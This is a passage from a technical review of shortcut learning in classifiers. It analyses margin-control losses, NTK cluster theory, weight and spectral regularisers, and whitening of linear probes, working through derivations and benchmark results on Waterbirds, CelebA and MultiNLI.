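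Proofs of this kind often have loose constants, so the effect may still occur when a sufficient condition is not met. However, the simulation is the only evidence that shortcut dependence occurs at ordinary sizes with fewer parameters than examples. The direction of the weights also converges so slowly that the simulation may have ended with a classifier still some way from the max-margin one. Puli and colleagues conclude in the paper that a bias towards max-margin is unsuitable for perception tasks, where the input itself determines the label, as a bird's body does. In the conference proceedings abstract, they write only that it "may be unsuitable".

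Changing the loss avoids the result of Theorem 1 only if it changes where training converges. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018) proved in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent on linear networks of any depth converges in the max-margin direction for a large family of losses, including cross-entropy, whose tails shrink faster than any polynomial. The result fails for losses with heavier tails, and Puli and colleagues leave open whether those losses also lead to shortcut dependence.

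Giving minority examples more weight in the loss does not help in this theory either, because the constraints of the max-margin problem stay the same, and so does its solution. Discarding majority examples until the groups are balanced changes the constraints and may reduce dependence on the shortcut, but the smaller dataset makes overfitting more likely.

### Why equal margins leave only the core feature

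The max-margin constraints allow a margin of 1 on one example and 20 on another. If the model puts no weight on noise, the majority and minority margins differ by 2*B w*ₛ, so any use of the shortcut makes the margins unequal. The noise weights could in principle close this gap, but Theorem 2 rules that out when there are more examples than dimensions.

If *d* < *n* and a linear classifier gives every training example the same positive margin *b*, then with probability 1 its weight on the core feature is *b* and all its other weights are zero.

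Requiring equal margins gives *n* linear equations in *d* unknown weights. A weight of *b* on the core feature solves them, since it produces a margin of *b* on every example. Any other solution would need some combination of the shortcut and noise coordinates to cancel exactly on every training example. Some choice of noise weights can achieve this for a limited number of examples, but each further example adds an equation with new random noise values, and the probability that it holds exactly is zero. The training set must also contain both groups, because if the shortcut always agreed with the label, a weight on the shortcut would have the same effect on the margins as a weight on the core feature.

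Unlike Theorem 1, this result has no large constants and applies to the simulation as it stands, with 300 dimensions and 1,000 examples. It does not by itself describe what happens when margins are only roughly equal, as they are when training stops early.

### The four losses

Cross-entropy always falls as the margin grows, so Puli and colleagues propose four losses that rise again once the margin passes a certain point. Here *m* is the margin, ℓ(*m*) is the cross-entropy at that margin, and σ(*a*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*a*)) is the sigmoid function.

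- **σ-damp:** ℓ(*m*(1 − σ(*m*/*T*))), where the temperature *T* sets the threshold.
- **σ-stitch:** ℓ(*m*) when *m* ≤ *u*, and ℓ(2*u* − *m*) when *m* > *u*.
- **marg-log:** ℓ(*m*) + λ log(1 + *m*²).
- **SD:** ℓ(*m*) + λ*m*².

Gradient descent raises an example's margin when the slope of the loss is negative and lowers it when the slope is positive. (The slope beyond the threshold is positive according to the formulas, although the paper's appendix calls it negative.) The table gives the slopes for *T* = 1, *u* = 2 and λ = 0.1.

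| Loss | Margin where the loss is lowest | Slope at margin 1 | Slope at margin 3 | Slope at margin 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | none | −0.269 | −0.047 | −0.002 |
| σ-damp | 1.28 | −0.031 | +0.041 | +0.006 |
| σ-stitch | 2 | −0.269 | +0.269 | +0.881 |
| marg-log | 2.65 | −0.169 | +0.013 | +0.030 |
| SD | 1.18 | −0.069 | +0.553 | +1.198 |

All four losses discourage a margin of 6, but with very different strengths. SD's slope, −1/(1 + e^*m*) + 2λ*m*, grows without limit, so the correction is strongest for the most extreme examples. σ-stitch reflects the cross-entropy curve at *u*, so its slope changes sign abruptly there and then approaches 1.

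The slope of marg-log is −1/(1 + e^*m*) + 2λ*m*/(1 + *m*²), which shrinks roughly as 2λ/*m* at large margins. The slope of σ-damp shrinks much faster. Its factor 1 − σ(*m*/*T*) decays exponentially, so the input to the cross-entropy returns to zero and the loss levels off at log 2, about 0.69. An example that already has a very large margin therefore receives almost no gradient to move it back towards the threshold.

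The stated threshold of σ-damp contains a slip. Puli and colleagues correctly calculate that the damped input, *m*(1 − σ(*m*/*T*)), can never exceed 0.278*T*. They then give 0.278*T* as the margin at which the loss is lowest. Setting the derivative of the damped input to zero gives

(*m*/*T*) σ(*m*/*T*) = 1,

and the solution is *m* ≈ 1.278*T*. At that margin the damping factor is about 0.218, and 1.278 × 0.218 is 0.278. So 0.278*T* is the height of the peak and 1.278*T* is its position. A later formula in the paper's appendix multiplies the logit by 1.278 to put the peak at a margin of 1, which agrees with this calculation. The slip does not affect Theorem 2, which holds for any positive margin, but it matters to anyone choosing *T* to obtain a particular margin.

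The equal-margins argument that explains SD's success on the linear task applies to all four losses. By Theorem 2, when there are fewer dimensions than examples, the classifier that uses only the core feature is the only minimiser of each loss. SD and σ-stitch are convex in the weights, so gradient descent has no other minimum to get stuck in. σ-damp and marg-log flatten out at large margins and are not convex, so their formulas alone do not guarantee that training reaches this classifier.

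In simulations, Puli and colleagues report perfect test accuracy for linear classifiers trained with σ-stitch, marg-log and SD, and near-perfect accuracy for σ-damp. The margin-control runs took under 5,000 passes through the data. Losses on the majority and minority groups also converged to similar values, as one would expect if the classifiers no longer relied on the shortcut.

In Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, more than 75% of the examples belong to one class, and a cap on all margins might lead the network to fit that class first and overfit the other. Puli and colleagues therefore give each class its own settings. σ-damp and σ-stitch use a separate temperature for each class, so the same margin produces a lower loss in one class than in the other. SD and marg-log use a separate target logit for each class, as in the variant of SD that *Gradient Starvation* used on CelebA. These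 versions encourage equal margins within each class, so the benchmark experiments do not test exactly the losses listed above.

### Two conditions for the guarantee

The guarantee requires a core feature that determines the label perfectly, and it requires fewer input dimensions than training examples.

If the core feature is noisy, no classifier that uses it alone can give every example the same margin, so the argument that equal margins favour the core feature no longer holds. Labels in real datasets can be noisy even when the task seems clear. Puli and colleagues trained a network with σ-damp on a subset of CelebA with 5,000 images in each group, so that gender no longer predicted hair colour. Its worst-group accuracy was 89%, and its errors included many images of blond people labelled as not blond. Some comments in CivilComments also have ambiguous labels.

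Lim and colleagues object that controlling the margin does not remove the problem even in linear networks. They compare SD with training on squared error, which also does not lead to the max-margin solution, and point out that networks trained this way still learn shortcuts. They conclude that the max-margin bias is not the only cause of shortcut learning. This does not contradict Theorem 2. In the linear task with *d* < *n*, the core feature fits every label exactly, so minimising squared error would also put all the weight on it. The objection applies to data where one of these two conditions fails.

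The condition on dimensions fails for nearly every modern network, since such networks usually have far more parameters than training examples. Puli and colleagues acknowledge that an overparameterised model has many equal-margin solutions and that something else must determine which one it learns. Some of those solutions use the shortcut. In high enough dimensions, the max-margin solution can itself have equal margins. *On the proliferation of support vectors in high dimensions* (2020) identifies settings in which, with high probability, every training example lies exactly at the minimum margin.

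Equal margins can leave a classifier reliant on the shortcut, as a calculation on the linear task shows. *B* is still 10, and there are still 1,000 examples, 100 of them in the minority group, but there are now 100,000 dimensions. The noise vectors are then nearly orthogonal, and we can calculate the equal-margin classifier with the smallest weight norm by treating them as exactly orthogonal. Every training example has a margin of 1. The shortcut contributes about +0.40 to each majority margin and −0.40 to each minority margin, the core feature less than 0.01, and noise the rest. The noise no longer helps on new minority examples, so the classifier gets almost all of them wrong. This classifier is also the max-margin solution, so combining a preference for equal margins with a preference for small weights changes nothing in this case.

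Puli and colleagues rely on weight decay to select among equal-margin solutions, and they support this with experiments, not a proof that it selects well. All their benchmark networks are overparameterised, and margin control gives higher worst-group accuracy than cross-entropy on each dataset. The small network described earlier also gave encouraging results. It has 20,000 weights in its first layer alone and was trained on only 3,000 examples, yet it reached 100% test accuracy with all four losses. However, its inputs had just 100 dimensions, so they contained much less noise that could be used to tell individual examples apart than photographs do.

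## Why the shortcut can survive a strong penalty

Equal margins rule out the shortcut only when the core feature determines the label exactly. If a photograph is too blurred to identify the bird by its shape, the background adds information about the label, and a classifier that uses it makes fewer errors on data like the training set. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a similar trade-off for regression, between reliance on the spurious feature and test loss. This implies that a spurious correlation can improve performance as long as the test data resemble the training data.

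A penalty on the logits can change how a network fits a limited training set, which explains the gains on the linear task. It does not change which features carry information, so with unlimited data, a network can still rely on the shortcut even under a very strong penalty.

### The best logit depends only on the label's probability

A short derivation shows this for SD. Take one input *x*, and let *p* be the probability that its label is +1, given everything visible in the input, background included. Suppose that the model is flexible enough to choose the logit *f* for this input separately from all others. The expected loss at *x* is

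*p* log(1 + e^(−*f*)) + (1 − *p*) log(1 + e^*f*) + (λ/2)*f*².

Setting its derivative to zero gives

σ(*f*) − *p* + λ*f* = 0,

where σ is the sigmoid function. The left side rises steadily with *f* and equals 1/2 − *p* at *f* = 0. The solution is therefore positive when *p* is above 1/2 and negative when *p* is below it, for every value of λ. The penalty makes the classifier less confident but never changes the predicted class.

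Suppose that the visible body shape indicates the right class in 80% of photographs and the background does so in 95%, that their errors are independent, and that both classes are equally common. The table gives the best logits for a bird whose body looks like a waterbird's.

| Background | Probability of waterbird | Logit, λ = 0 | Logit, λ = 0.1 | Logit, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| water | 0.987 | 4.33 | 1.58 | 0.39 |
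| land | 0.174 | −1.56 | −0.98 | −0.26 |

The classifier follows the background whenever the background and the body disagree, at every penalty strength. The penalty also increases the background's relative influence. Without the penalty, changing the background moves the logit 2.1 times as far as changing the body. At λ = 1 the ratio is 5.0, because the penalty compresses large logits more than small ones, and the logits are largest where the two cues agree.

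The same conclusion holds for σ-damp, σ-stitch and marg-log. Each of these losses is lower at a margin of *m* than at −*m* for any positive *m*, so when *p* exceeds 1/2, a negative logit has a higher expected loss than the positive logit of the same size. More generally, for any loss of this kind, the expected loss of a given logit depends on the input only through *p*, so it is the same whether that probability comes from the bird's body or from the lake.

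### Class-specific penalties move the threshold

Separate settings for each class change the value of *p* at which the prediction switches. If the positive class has penalty strength λ₊ and target logit γ₊, and the negative class has λ₋ and γ₋, the SD classifier predicts the positive class when

*p* > (1/2 − λ₋γ₋) / (1 + λ₊γ₊ − λ₋γ₋).

With the settings that *Gradient Starvation* used for CelebA, and blond as the positive class, the threshold falls from 0.5 to about 0.465. The lower threshold accepts more borderline cases, but it treats all faces with the same *p* alike, so gender can still affect the prediction through *p*. For example, a woman and a man may have equally ambiguous hair, but because blond men are rare in the data, the probability of blond is 0.6 for the woman and 0.3 for the man. The classifier then calls only the woman blond under either threshold.

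### When the shortcut adds no information

The derivation does not show that SD must fail on every noisy dataset. Puli and colleagues point out that the best predictor can depend on the core feature alone even when that feature does not determine the label, as long as the rest of the input doesn't help predict the label once the core feature is known. If annotators mislabelled comments at random, for example, *p* would depend only on the comment's content. But if they were more likely to label an ambiguous comment toxic when it mentioned a particular identity, the mention would help predict the label.

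When the shortcut adds nothing, plain cross-entropy and SD have the same decision boundary with unlimited data, and neither uses the shortcut. The penalty's benefit on the linear task must therefore depend on the training set being limited.

Real networks also differ from the derivation in that they do not set each logit separately and they stop training after a finite time. A penalty can change their decision boundary, but the derivation gives no reason to expect the boundary to always move away from the shortcut.

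### Clusters and the directions a linear network favours

Lim and colleagues examine a linear network trained on unlimited data from several Gaussian clusters. This model cannot choose each logit separately. Cluster *k* has a share π*ₖ* of the data, a mean μ*ₖ* and noise of variance σ*ₖ*² in every direction. Examples in which the shortcut agrees with the label form the heavy clusters, those with a large π*ₖ*, and the exceptions form light ones. To support this picture, the researchers plot Waterbirds and Colored MNIST images in two dimensions with t-SNE, which keeps similar inputs close together, and find that the images cluster by the shortcut.

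Proposition 3.1 gives the eigenfunctions of the NTK, which are the continuous counterpart of its eigenvectors. For a linear network they are projections of the input onto fixed directions. The eigenvalue of a direction *v* is

*V* + *a*,

where *V* = Σ π*ₖ*σ*ₖ*² is the average noise variance, and *a* is the eigenvalue of the matrix Σ π*ₖ*μ*ₖ*μ*ₖ*ᵀ for that direction. Directions that point towards heavy clusters have a large *a*, so the network learns them sooner. A direction that separates two clusters with nearly equal means has a small one. If a waterbird on land looks much like a landbird on land, the network will be slow to learn the difference.

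Learning a direction sooner does not imply relying on it more at the end of training. Proposition 3.2 deals with the end point, for squared-error loss with the label as the target. The weight on direction *v* is

*w* = (Σ₊ π*ₖ* μ*ₖ*·*v* − Σ₋ π*ₖ* μ*ₖ*·*v*) / (*V* + *a*),

where the sums run over the positive and negative clusters. The numerator measures how well the direction agrees with the label on average, and the denominator is the eigenvalue from Proposition 3.1. The formula describes the best linear function for the data, so unlike Proposition 3.1 it does not require a very wide network with a constant kernel.

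A small example shows what the noise does. Two positive clusters sit at (1, 0) and (0, 1), two negative ones sit at (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and the two clusters on the horizontal axis hold 90% of the data. The weights are 0.9/(σ² + 0.9) on the horizontal coordinate and 0.1/(σ² + 0.1) on the vertical one.

| Noise variance σ² | Horizontal weight | Vertical weight | Errors, majority clusters | Errors, minority clusters |
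|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.91 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.3% | 6.2% |
| 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.29 | 3.0% | 24.6% |

When the clusters are tight, the two weights are almost equal, even though one axis has nine times as much data. As the noise grows, the boundary tilts towards the minority clusters. At σ² = 0.25, equal weights would give an error rate of 7.9% in every cluster.

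This example is Puli and colleagues' linear task with its axes turned by 45 degrees and some noise added. The sum of the two coordinates is +1 at the centre of each positive cluster and −1 at the centre of each negative one, so it is a core feature. The horizontal coordinate minus the vertical one agrees with the label in 90% of cases, so it is a shortcut. A model that weights the two coordinates equally uses only the core feature, and any extra weight on the horizontal coordinate makes it use the shortcut too. The squared-error solution therefore uses the shortcut because of the noise.

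Lim and colleagues confirmed the pattern with a two-layer network that has a non-linear activation function, unlike the network in the theory. They trained it on four clusters in the plane, with the shortcut clusters on the horizontal axis, and varied the clusters' shares and variances. The shares affected the decision boundary only when the variances were not small.

### A very strong penalty acts like squared error

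By Corollary 3.3, as λ grows without limit, the ratio between any two weights of a linear network trained with SD approaches their ratio under squared error, provided neither denominator is zero. The decision boundary depends only on these ratios, so SD's boundary approaches the squared-error boundary.

The proof starts from the condition for the best weight on direction *j*:

λ*w*ⱼ E[*f*ⱼ²] = E[*y f*ⱼ / (1 + e^(*y f*))],

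where *f*ⱼ is the projection of the input onto that direction, *f* is the whole logit and E is the average over the data. A larger λ pushes all the weights towards zero, and the factor 1/(1 + e^(*y f*)) then approaches 1/2 for every example. Each weight becomes proportional to E[*y f*ⱼ]/E[*f*ⱼ²], which is the squared-error solution. If the original loss is already squared error, adding the penalty divides every weight by 1 + λ and leaves the boundary exactly where it was.

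A series expansion shows how strong the penalty has to be. For small margins, log(1 + e^(−*m*)) is close to log 2 − *m*/2 + *m*²/8. Adding (λ/2)*m*² and completing the square turns the SD loss into a squared error with a target margin of

2/(4λ + 1).

At λ = 1 this target is 0.40, which matches SD's exact final margin to two decimal places. At λ = 0.1 the target is 1.43 and the exact margin is 1.63, and at λ = 0.01 they are 1.92 and 3.36. The corollary therefore approximates SD well at λ = 1 but poorly at the weak penalty that *Gradient Starvation* used on CIFAR-10.

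Lim and colleagues tested the corollary with the same kind of two-layer network and four clusters. They trained with cross-entropy and with squared error, each with and without the SD penalty, at λ = 0.1 and λ = 1.0. Adding the penalty left the squared-error boundary unchanged but changed the cross-entropy boundary, which matched the squared-error one at λ = 1.0. They show the boundaries only as pictures, without error rates or a measure of the distance between them, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

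Lim and colleagues attribute the shortcut bias that remains under SD to learning the label itself. This conclusion needs both the corollary, which equates strong SD with squared error, and Proposition 3.2, which shows that squared error favours the heavy clusters when the noise is not small. When the clusters are tight, squared error and strong SD both give the shortcut almost no weight.

The paper states that its theory covers only a linear network on a Gaussian mixture and that Proposition 3.1 assumes infinite width. For larger networks, the researchers measure how easily a network learns a given label, but this measure can miss a shortcut when a stronger one is present. They also warn that a longer cluster mean raises the eigenvalue but lowers the final weight, so the NTK's spectrum may be a poor guide to a feature's influence after training.

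By their formula, this last statement holds only for long means. With orthogonal means, the weight for a cluster is π*L*/(*V* + π*L*²), where *L* is the length of its mean. This weight rises with *L* until *L*² = *V*/π, then falls. A heavy cluster with a very short mean therefore gets a small weight, although Lim and colleagues suggest that it could still have the stronger influence on the boundary.

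### How much noise in the core feature is too much

Corollary 3.3 is compatible with Puli and colleagues' Theorem 2, which assumes a core feature without noise. Keep the shortcut *Bz* from the linear task, but replace the exact core feature with *y* + ε, where ε is Gaussian noise of variance *s*. Let *r* be the correlation between shortcut and label, which is 0.8 when they agree in 90% of the examples. With unlimited data, the other noise coordinates get no weight, and the least-squares weights solve two equations:

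(1 + *s*)*w*_c + *r*(*B w*ₛ) = 1

*r w*_c + *B w*ₛ = *r*

The second equation gives *B w*ₛ = *r*(1 − *w*_c). The shortcut gets weight to the extent that the core feature's weight falls short of 1, and noise causes that shortfall. Dividing the shortcut's contribution by the core feature's gives

*B w*ₛ / *w*_c = *s r* / (1 − *r*²).

*B* no longer appears. Least squares divides out the scale of each feature, much as whitening the inputs would, so making the shortcut ten times larger only makes its weight ten times smaller. The shortcut therefore loses the advantage of its scale under the penalty but keeps its statistical advantage.

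Plain cross-entropy also has an exact solution in this example. The best logit is 2(*y* + ε)/*s* plus *z* log((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)), so the ratio is (*s*/2) log((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)). The table compares the two at *r* = 0.8 and gives the resulting accuracy on new minority examples.

| Noise variance *s* | Ratio, very strong SD | Ratio, no penalty | Minority accuracy, very strong SD | Minority accuracy, no penalty | Minority accuracy, core feature only |
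|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 99.3% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| 0.45 | 1.0 | 0.49 | 50% | 77% | 93% |
| 1 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 11% | 46% | 84% |

The row with *s* = 0 is the setting of Theorem 2, where the shortcut gets no weight. The guarantee weakens gradually, since a little noise makes the classifier rely only slightly on the shortcut. But at *s* = 0.45 the two features contribute equally, and with more noise the classifier gets most minority examples wrong.

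A stronger correlation lowers the amount of noise that the classifier can tolerate. The ratio reaches 1 at *s* = (1 − *r*²)/*r*, which is 0.45 at *r* = 0.8 but only 0.21 at *r* = 0.9, the correlation in the Waterbirds training set. In this model, a core feature that classifies 89% of examples correctly on its own has a noise variance of about 0.66. Puli and colleagues reached 89% worst-group accuracy on their balanced subset of CelebA, although a real network's errors need not come from Gaussian noise.

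Compared with plain cross-entropy, a very strong SD penalty roughly doubles the shortcut's relative contribution here and lowers minority accuracy. This does not contradict the derivation for a flexible model, in which the predicted class never changes. With SD, the best logit at each input is no longer a linear function of the features, so a linear classifier can only approximate it, and here the approximation relies more on the shortcut. A more flexible model could stay closer to the original boundary. A moderate λ gives a classifier somewhere on the path from the no-penalty columns to the strong-penalty ones.

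The comparison would look different with a small training set and many noise coordinates. Cross-entropy would move towards the max-margin solution, which depends on *B*. This happened in the original linear task, where SD was far more accurate than cross-entropy. Whether SD helps on a real dataset therefore depends on how much of the shortcut's advantage comes from scale and memorised noise, and how much comes from information that the core feature lacks.

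Using that information improves accuracy as long as the correlation holds. At *s* = 1, when 90% of examples belong to the majority group, the cross-entropy classifier gets 93% right, compared with 84% for the core feature alone. Selecting a classifier by average accuracy on data like the training set would therefore favour the one that uses the shortcut.

### Penalties on weights can suppress core features

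Regularisers that act on the weights face a related difficulty. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, analyse five of them in a linear layer whose inputs are features extracted by other networks. Some inputs are known concepts, which domain knowledge identifies as causes of the label. The rest are a mixture of shortcuts and unknown concepts, which are core features that nobody has identified as such.

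Here, L1 regularisation penalises the absolute values of the weights on the mixed features, and L2 regularisation penalises their squares. EYE (Expert Yielded Estimates) combines the two to favour known concepts. Causal regularisation and causal-effect regularisation are versions of L2 that penalise a feature more when it is unlikely to cause the label or has a small estimated effect on it. Hong and colleagues mention SD as related work but do not analyse or test it, so their results do not directly apply to penalties on logits.

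Their Proposition 1 states that L1 and EYE can increase the weight on a shortcut, whereas L2 and the causal versions cannot. The claim about L2 is too strong, as the noise-free case of the previous example shows. With *s* = 0, *r* = 0.8 and *B* = 1, least squares gives the core feature a weight of 1 and the shortcut a weight of 0. Adding an L2 penalty of strength 1 changes these to 0.40 and 0.24, because the penalty is smaller for two moderate weights than for one large one. The proof shows that weights shrink along the eigenvectors of a covariance matrix, but this does not imply that the weight on each feature shrinks.

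In the same example, the ratio of shortcut to core contribution under L2 is 0.59 at *B* = 1 and rises to 2.2 at *B* = 10, because a larger shortcut needs a smaller weight. Under SD, the ratio is 0 at both values of *B*, whatever the penalty strength, by the equal-margins argument.

Hong and colleagues' experiments also show L2 making matters worse. In one experiment, they generated the shortcut from a known concept, an unknown concept and noise, and varied the shortcut's correlation with the unknown concept in the training data. The table gives the mean squared error on the test data, where that correlation no longer held.

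| Correlation of shortcut with unknown concept | No penalty | L1 | L2 | EYE | Causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.04 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 1.57 | 0.00 |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 1.32 | 4.30 | 0.00 |
| 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 1.48 | 5.89 | 0.00 |

At the lowest correlation, L2 removes almost all of the error, but at the highest it makes the error six times as large as with no penalty. L1 performs much better in this experiment, but it fails in another of the researchers' experiments, where the shortcut gives a sparser solution because it can replace two unknown concepts. Causal-effect regularisation does well throughout, but the researchers set its penalties by hand because they knew which feature was the shortcut, and a method without shortcut annotations does not have this information.

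Among the core features, the penalties mainly suppress the unknown concepts. L1 and EYE pushed the weights of these concepts close to zero when the shortcut was correlated with them. On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which negation words served as the shortcut, penalties above 0.01 reduced the weight on the shortcut but also harmed prediction. Replacing the linear model with a small neural network made the penalties even less effective, including when the shortcut was correlated only with known concepts.

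## Penalties on the spectrum of weights and features

The singular values of a weight matrix measure how strongly it stretches vectors in different directions. The eigenvalues of a covariance matrix measure how much the data vary in different directions. Several methods change one of these sets of values, called spectra, instead of penalising the logits. A spectrum shows how large the value for each direction is, but not whether that direction corresponds to the bird in an image or to the lake behind it. A method that uses the spectrum alone can therefore target a shortcut only if shortcuts tend to have values of a particular size.

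### Spectral norm regularisation

Yoshida and Miyato add the following penalty to the training loss:

(λ/2) Σ σ(*W*)²

The sum runs over the network's layers, *W* is a layer's weight matrix, and σ(*W*) is its largest singular value. Most networks use piecewise linear activation functions, so the network is linear near any given input. The common ReLU activation sets negative values to zero, which cannot lengthen a vector. A small change in the input therefore changes the output by at most the length of that change times the product of all the σ(*W*).

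Computing singular values exactly at every training step would be slow, so the method approximates them by power iteration. It starts from a random vector *v*, computes *u* = *Wv*, then replaces *v* with *W*ᵀ*u*. Each round amplifies the component of *v* along the top singular direction more than the other components, so the length of *W*ᵀ*u* divided by the length of *u* approaches σ(*W*). (The paper prints this ratio inverted, which would give 1/σ(*W*).) The weights change little between steps, so one round per step is enough if the method keeps *v* from the previous step.

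Weight decay penalises the sum of a weight matrix's squared singular values and so shrinks the matrix in every direction, whereas the spectral penalty shrinks it only in the direction with the largest singular value. On CIFAR-100, with batches of 4,096 images, a network trained with the spectral penalty reached 69.7% test accuracy, compared with 67.1% for weight decay and 63.9% for no penalty. With batches of 64, weight decay was slightly better, at 71.8% against 70.9%.

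Nobody seems to have published a direct test of this method against a shortcut, and its formula gives little reason to expect a benefit. The bound covers every input direction alike, so it limits the response to a change in the beak as much as to a change in the background. In a linear classifier with one logit, the weight matrix is a single row whose only singular value is its length, so the penalty is ordinary weight decay. On separable data, very weak weight decay leads to the max-margin solution, which can depend more on the shortcut than on the core feature.

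### Whitening and its equivalence with SD

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, explain this preference through the covariance of the features. They study linear probes, which are linear classifiers fitted to the features of an already trained network. Suppose that the features have mean zero and that their variance along the *k*-th eigenvector of the covariance matrix is *c*ₖ. If the classifier's weight on that direction is *w*ₖ, the direction's typical contribution to the logit is *v*ₖ = √*c*ₖ *w*ₖ. The squared weight norm is then

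‖*w*‖² = Σₖ *v*ₖ² / *c*ₖ.

For the same contribution to the logit, a direction with variance 100 adds a hundredth as much to the squared weight norm as a direction with variance 1. The max-margin solution minimises this norm, so it favours high-variance directions, as does an L2 penalty of any fixed strength.

Whitening divides each direction by √*c*ₖ before the classifier is fitted, and the squared norm becomes Σₖ *v*ₖ². With centred data this is also the variance of the logits, which gives

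Σₖ *v*ₖ² = (1/(*n* − 1)) Σᵢ *m*ᵢ²,

where *m*ᵢ is the margin of example *i*. The max-margin classifier on whitened features therefore has the smallest possible sum of squared margins, provided that every margin is at least 1. If some classifier can give every example a margin of exactly 1, whitening leads to equal margins, as margin control does.

The SD penalty is a multiple of the sum of squared logits. By the same identity, for a linear model with centred features and a target logit of zero, it is an L2 penalty on the weights after whitening. SD is then the same optimisation problem as L2-regularised logistic regression on whitened features.

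This equivalence does not extend to the variant of SD with non-zero targets. It also holds only for a linear model on fixed features, whereas SD in a deep network shapes the features as well. Holstege and colleagues cite the lack of an extra hyperparameter as an advantage of whitening. However, their probes still need an L2 penalty, and on whitened features the strength of that penalty has the same role as SD's λ.

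### What whitening leaves of the shortcut

Holstege and colleagues' Theorem 1 describes the whitened max-margin classifier on a noisy version of Puli and colleagues' linear task. The core feature is the label plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². The shortcut also has noise of variance σ², and a factor γ then multiplies the result. The label and the noise-free shortcut have correlation ρ. There are *q* further coordinates of pure noise. The theorem assumes equally large classes and lets *q* and the number of examples *n* grow together, with *q*/*n* approaching a constant above 1. The two weights then approach

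core: (1 + σ² − ρ²) / *D*

shortcut: ρσ² / (γ*D*)

with *D* = (1 + σ²)² − ρ².

The shortcut's contribution to the logit is γ times its weight, so γ cancels. The contribution is still zero only if the noise variance σ² is zero. The ratio of the shortcut's contribution to the core feature's is ρσ²/(1 + σ² − ρ²). At ρ = 0.8, this ratio is 0.02 when σ² is 0.01, 0.33 when σ² is 0.25, and 0.59 when σ² is 1. These limits are the least-squares weights, so whitening has the same weakness as a very strong SD penalty.

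In the theorem, the ratio always stays below 1 only because both features are equally noisy. When the core feature is much noisier than the shortcut, as with a blurred bird in front of a clearly visible lake, the shortcut can still contribute more than the core feature after whitening.

The theorem also holds the total variance of the noise coordinates fixed as the training set grows, so fitting every label through noise becomes increasingly hard relative to learning the core feature. In Puli and colleagues' original task, each noise coordinate has variance 1, so the total grows with the number of coordinates. The table shows the effect of this difference at finite size, calculated from an expression in the theorem's proof for 1,000 examples and 2,000 noise coordinates, with γ = 5, ρ = 0.8 and σ² = 0.01.

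| Total variance of the noise coordinates | Core contribution | Shortcut contribution |
|---|---|---|
| fixed, with unlimited examples (Theorem 1) | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| 400, as in Holstege and colleagues' simulation | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| 2,000, or 1 for each coordinate | 0.28 | 0.55 |

In the last row, the shortcut outweighs the core feature even after whitening. When there are more noise coordinates than examples, the whitened max-margin classifier is the equal-margin classifier with the smallest weight norm. This classifier can rely on the shortcut when there is enough noise to fit the exceptions to the shortcut.

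Whitening removes the shortcut completely when the features are noise-free and have fewer dimensions than there are examples. Holstege and colleagues derive this from Puli and colleagues' Theorem 2, because the whitened classifier has equal margins under these conditions.

In their simulation, which has slightly noisy features, whitening gives almost perfect accuracy when there are fewer noise coordinates than examples. When there are more, it still does much better than no preprocessing. Plain whitening performs poorly when the two numbers are about equal, because some directions then have almost no variance in the sample, and dividing by their tiny standard deviations greatly inflates them. The researchers therefore use a shrinkage estimate of the covariance matrix, which adjusts each eigenvalue. The table above assumes plain whitening, so its figures may not match their simulation.

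### Whitening on the benchmarks

Holstege and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on Waterbirds and CelebA, and the language model BERT on MultiNLI. They then fitted a logistic regression to the last-layer features, giving both classes equal weight on the image datasets. They chose the L2 penalty strength by class-balanced accuracy on validation data with the same spurious correlation, so they used no group labels at any stage.

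On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points compared with no preprocessing, averaged over ten training runs. It also produced a statistically significant gain on CelebA, but the difference on MultiNLI was not significant. The average of the group accuracies also rose on both image datasets, so losses in other groups did not offset the worst group's gains.

To find out why whitening helped, the researchers divided the variance of the logits by the squared weight norm. This ratio, the Rayleigh quotient, is large when a classifier relies on high-variance directions. Without preprocessing, the classifiers relied on the directions with the most variance, and after whitening they relied on directions with much less variance.

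The quotient does not fully explain accuracy, however. On MultiNLI it fell without a clear change in worst-group accuracy. It also fell with standardisation, which gives each coordinate unit variance but keeps the correlations between coordinates. Yet on Waterbirds, standardisation did 23.6 points worse than whitening, which puts it about 10 points below no preprocessing. Moving a classifier away from high-variance directions is therefore not enough to improve it. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes high-variance features are the spurious ones, and suggest this may not be true of the negation words in MultiNLI.

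Whitening also helped on Waterbirds when the researchers combined it with Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), which refits the last layer on data with groups of equal size. It made no significant difference in most of the other combinations they tried, and it lowered worst-group accuracy by 0.8 points in one.

Whitening uses a single covariance matrix for all the training data, which may limit how much it helps small groups. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) reports that within each class, the minority group's features have larger covariance eigenvalues than the majority group's. The few waterbirds on land barely affect the shared matrix, so whitening does not remove this difference.

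### Flattening the spectrum during training

A network can also learn features with a flatter spectrum in the first place. Ghanooni, Mustafa and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Features in Contrastive Learning with Spectral Regularization*, apply this idea to networks that learn from unlabelled images by giving similar features to two altered copies of the same image, such as two crops. The researchers trace these networks' reliance on spurious features to the dominant singular directions of the feature matrix, which the networks come to depend on early in training. Their regulariser pushes the eigenvalues of the feature covariance matrix towards equality, so that more directions carry information. It needs neither class labels nor shortcut labels.

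They report consistent gains in robustness and in transfer to other tasks with two training methods, SimCLR and SimSiam. The regulariser relies on the same assumption as whitening, that the shortcut benefits from a large eigenvalue. But whitening can only rescale features the network has already learned, whereas a regulariser can affect which features the network learns.

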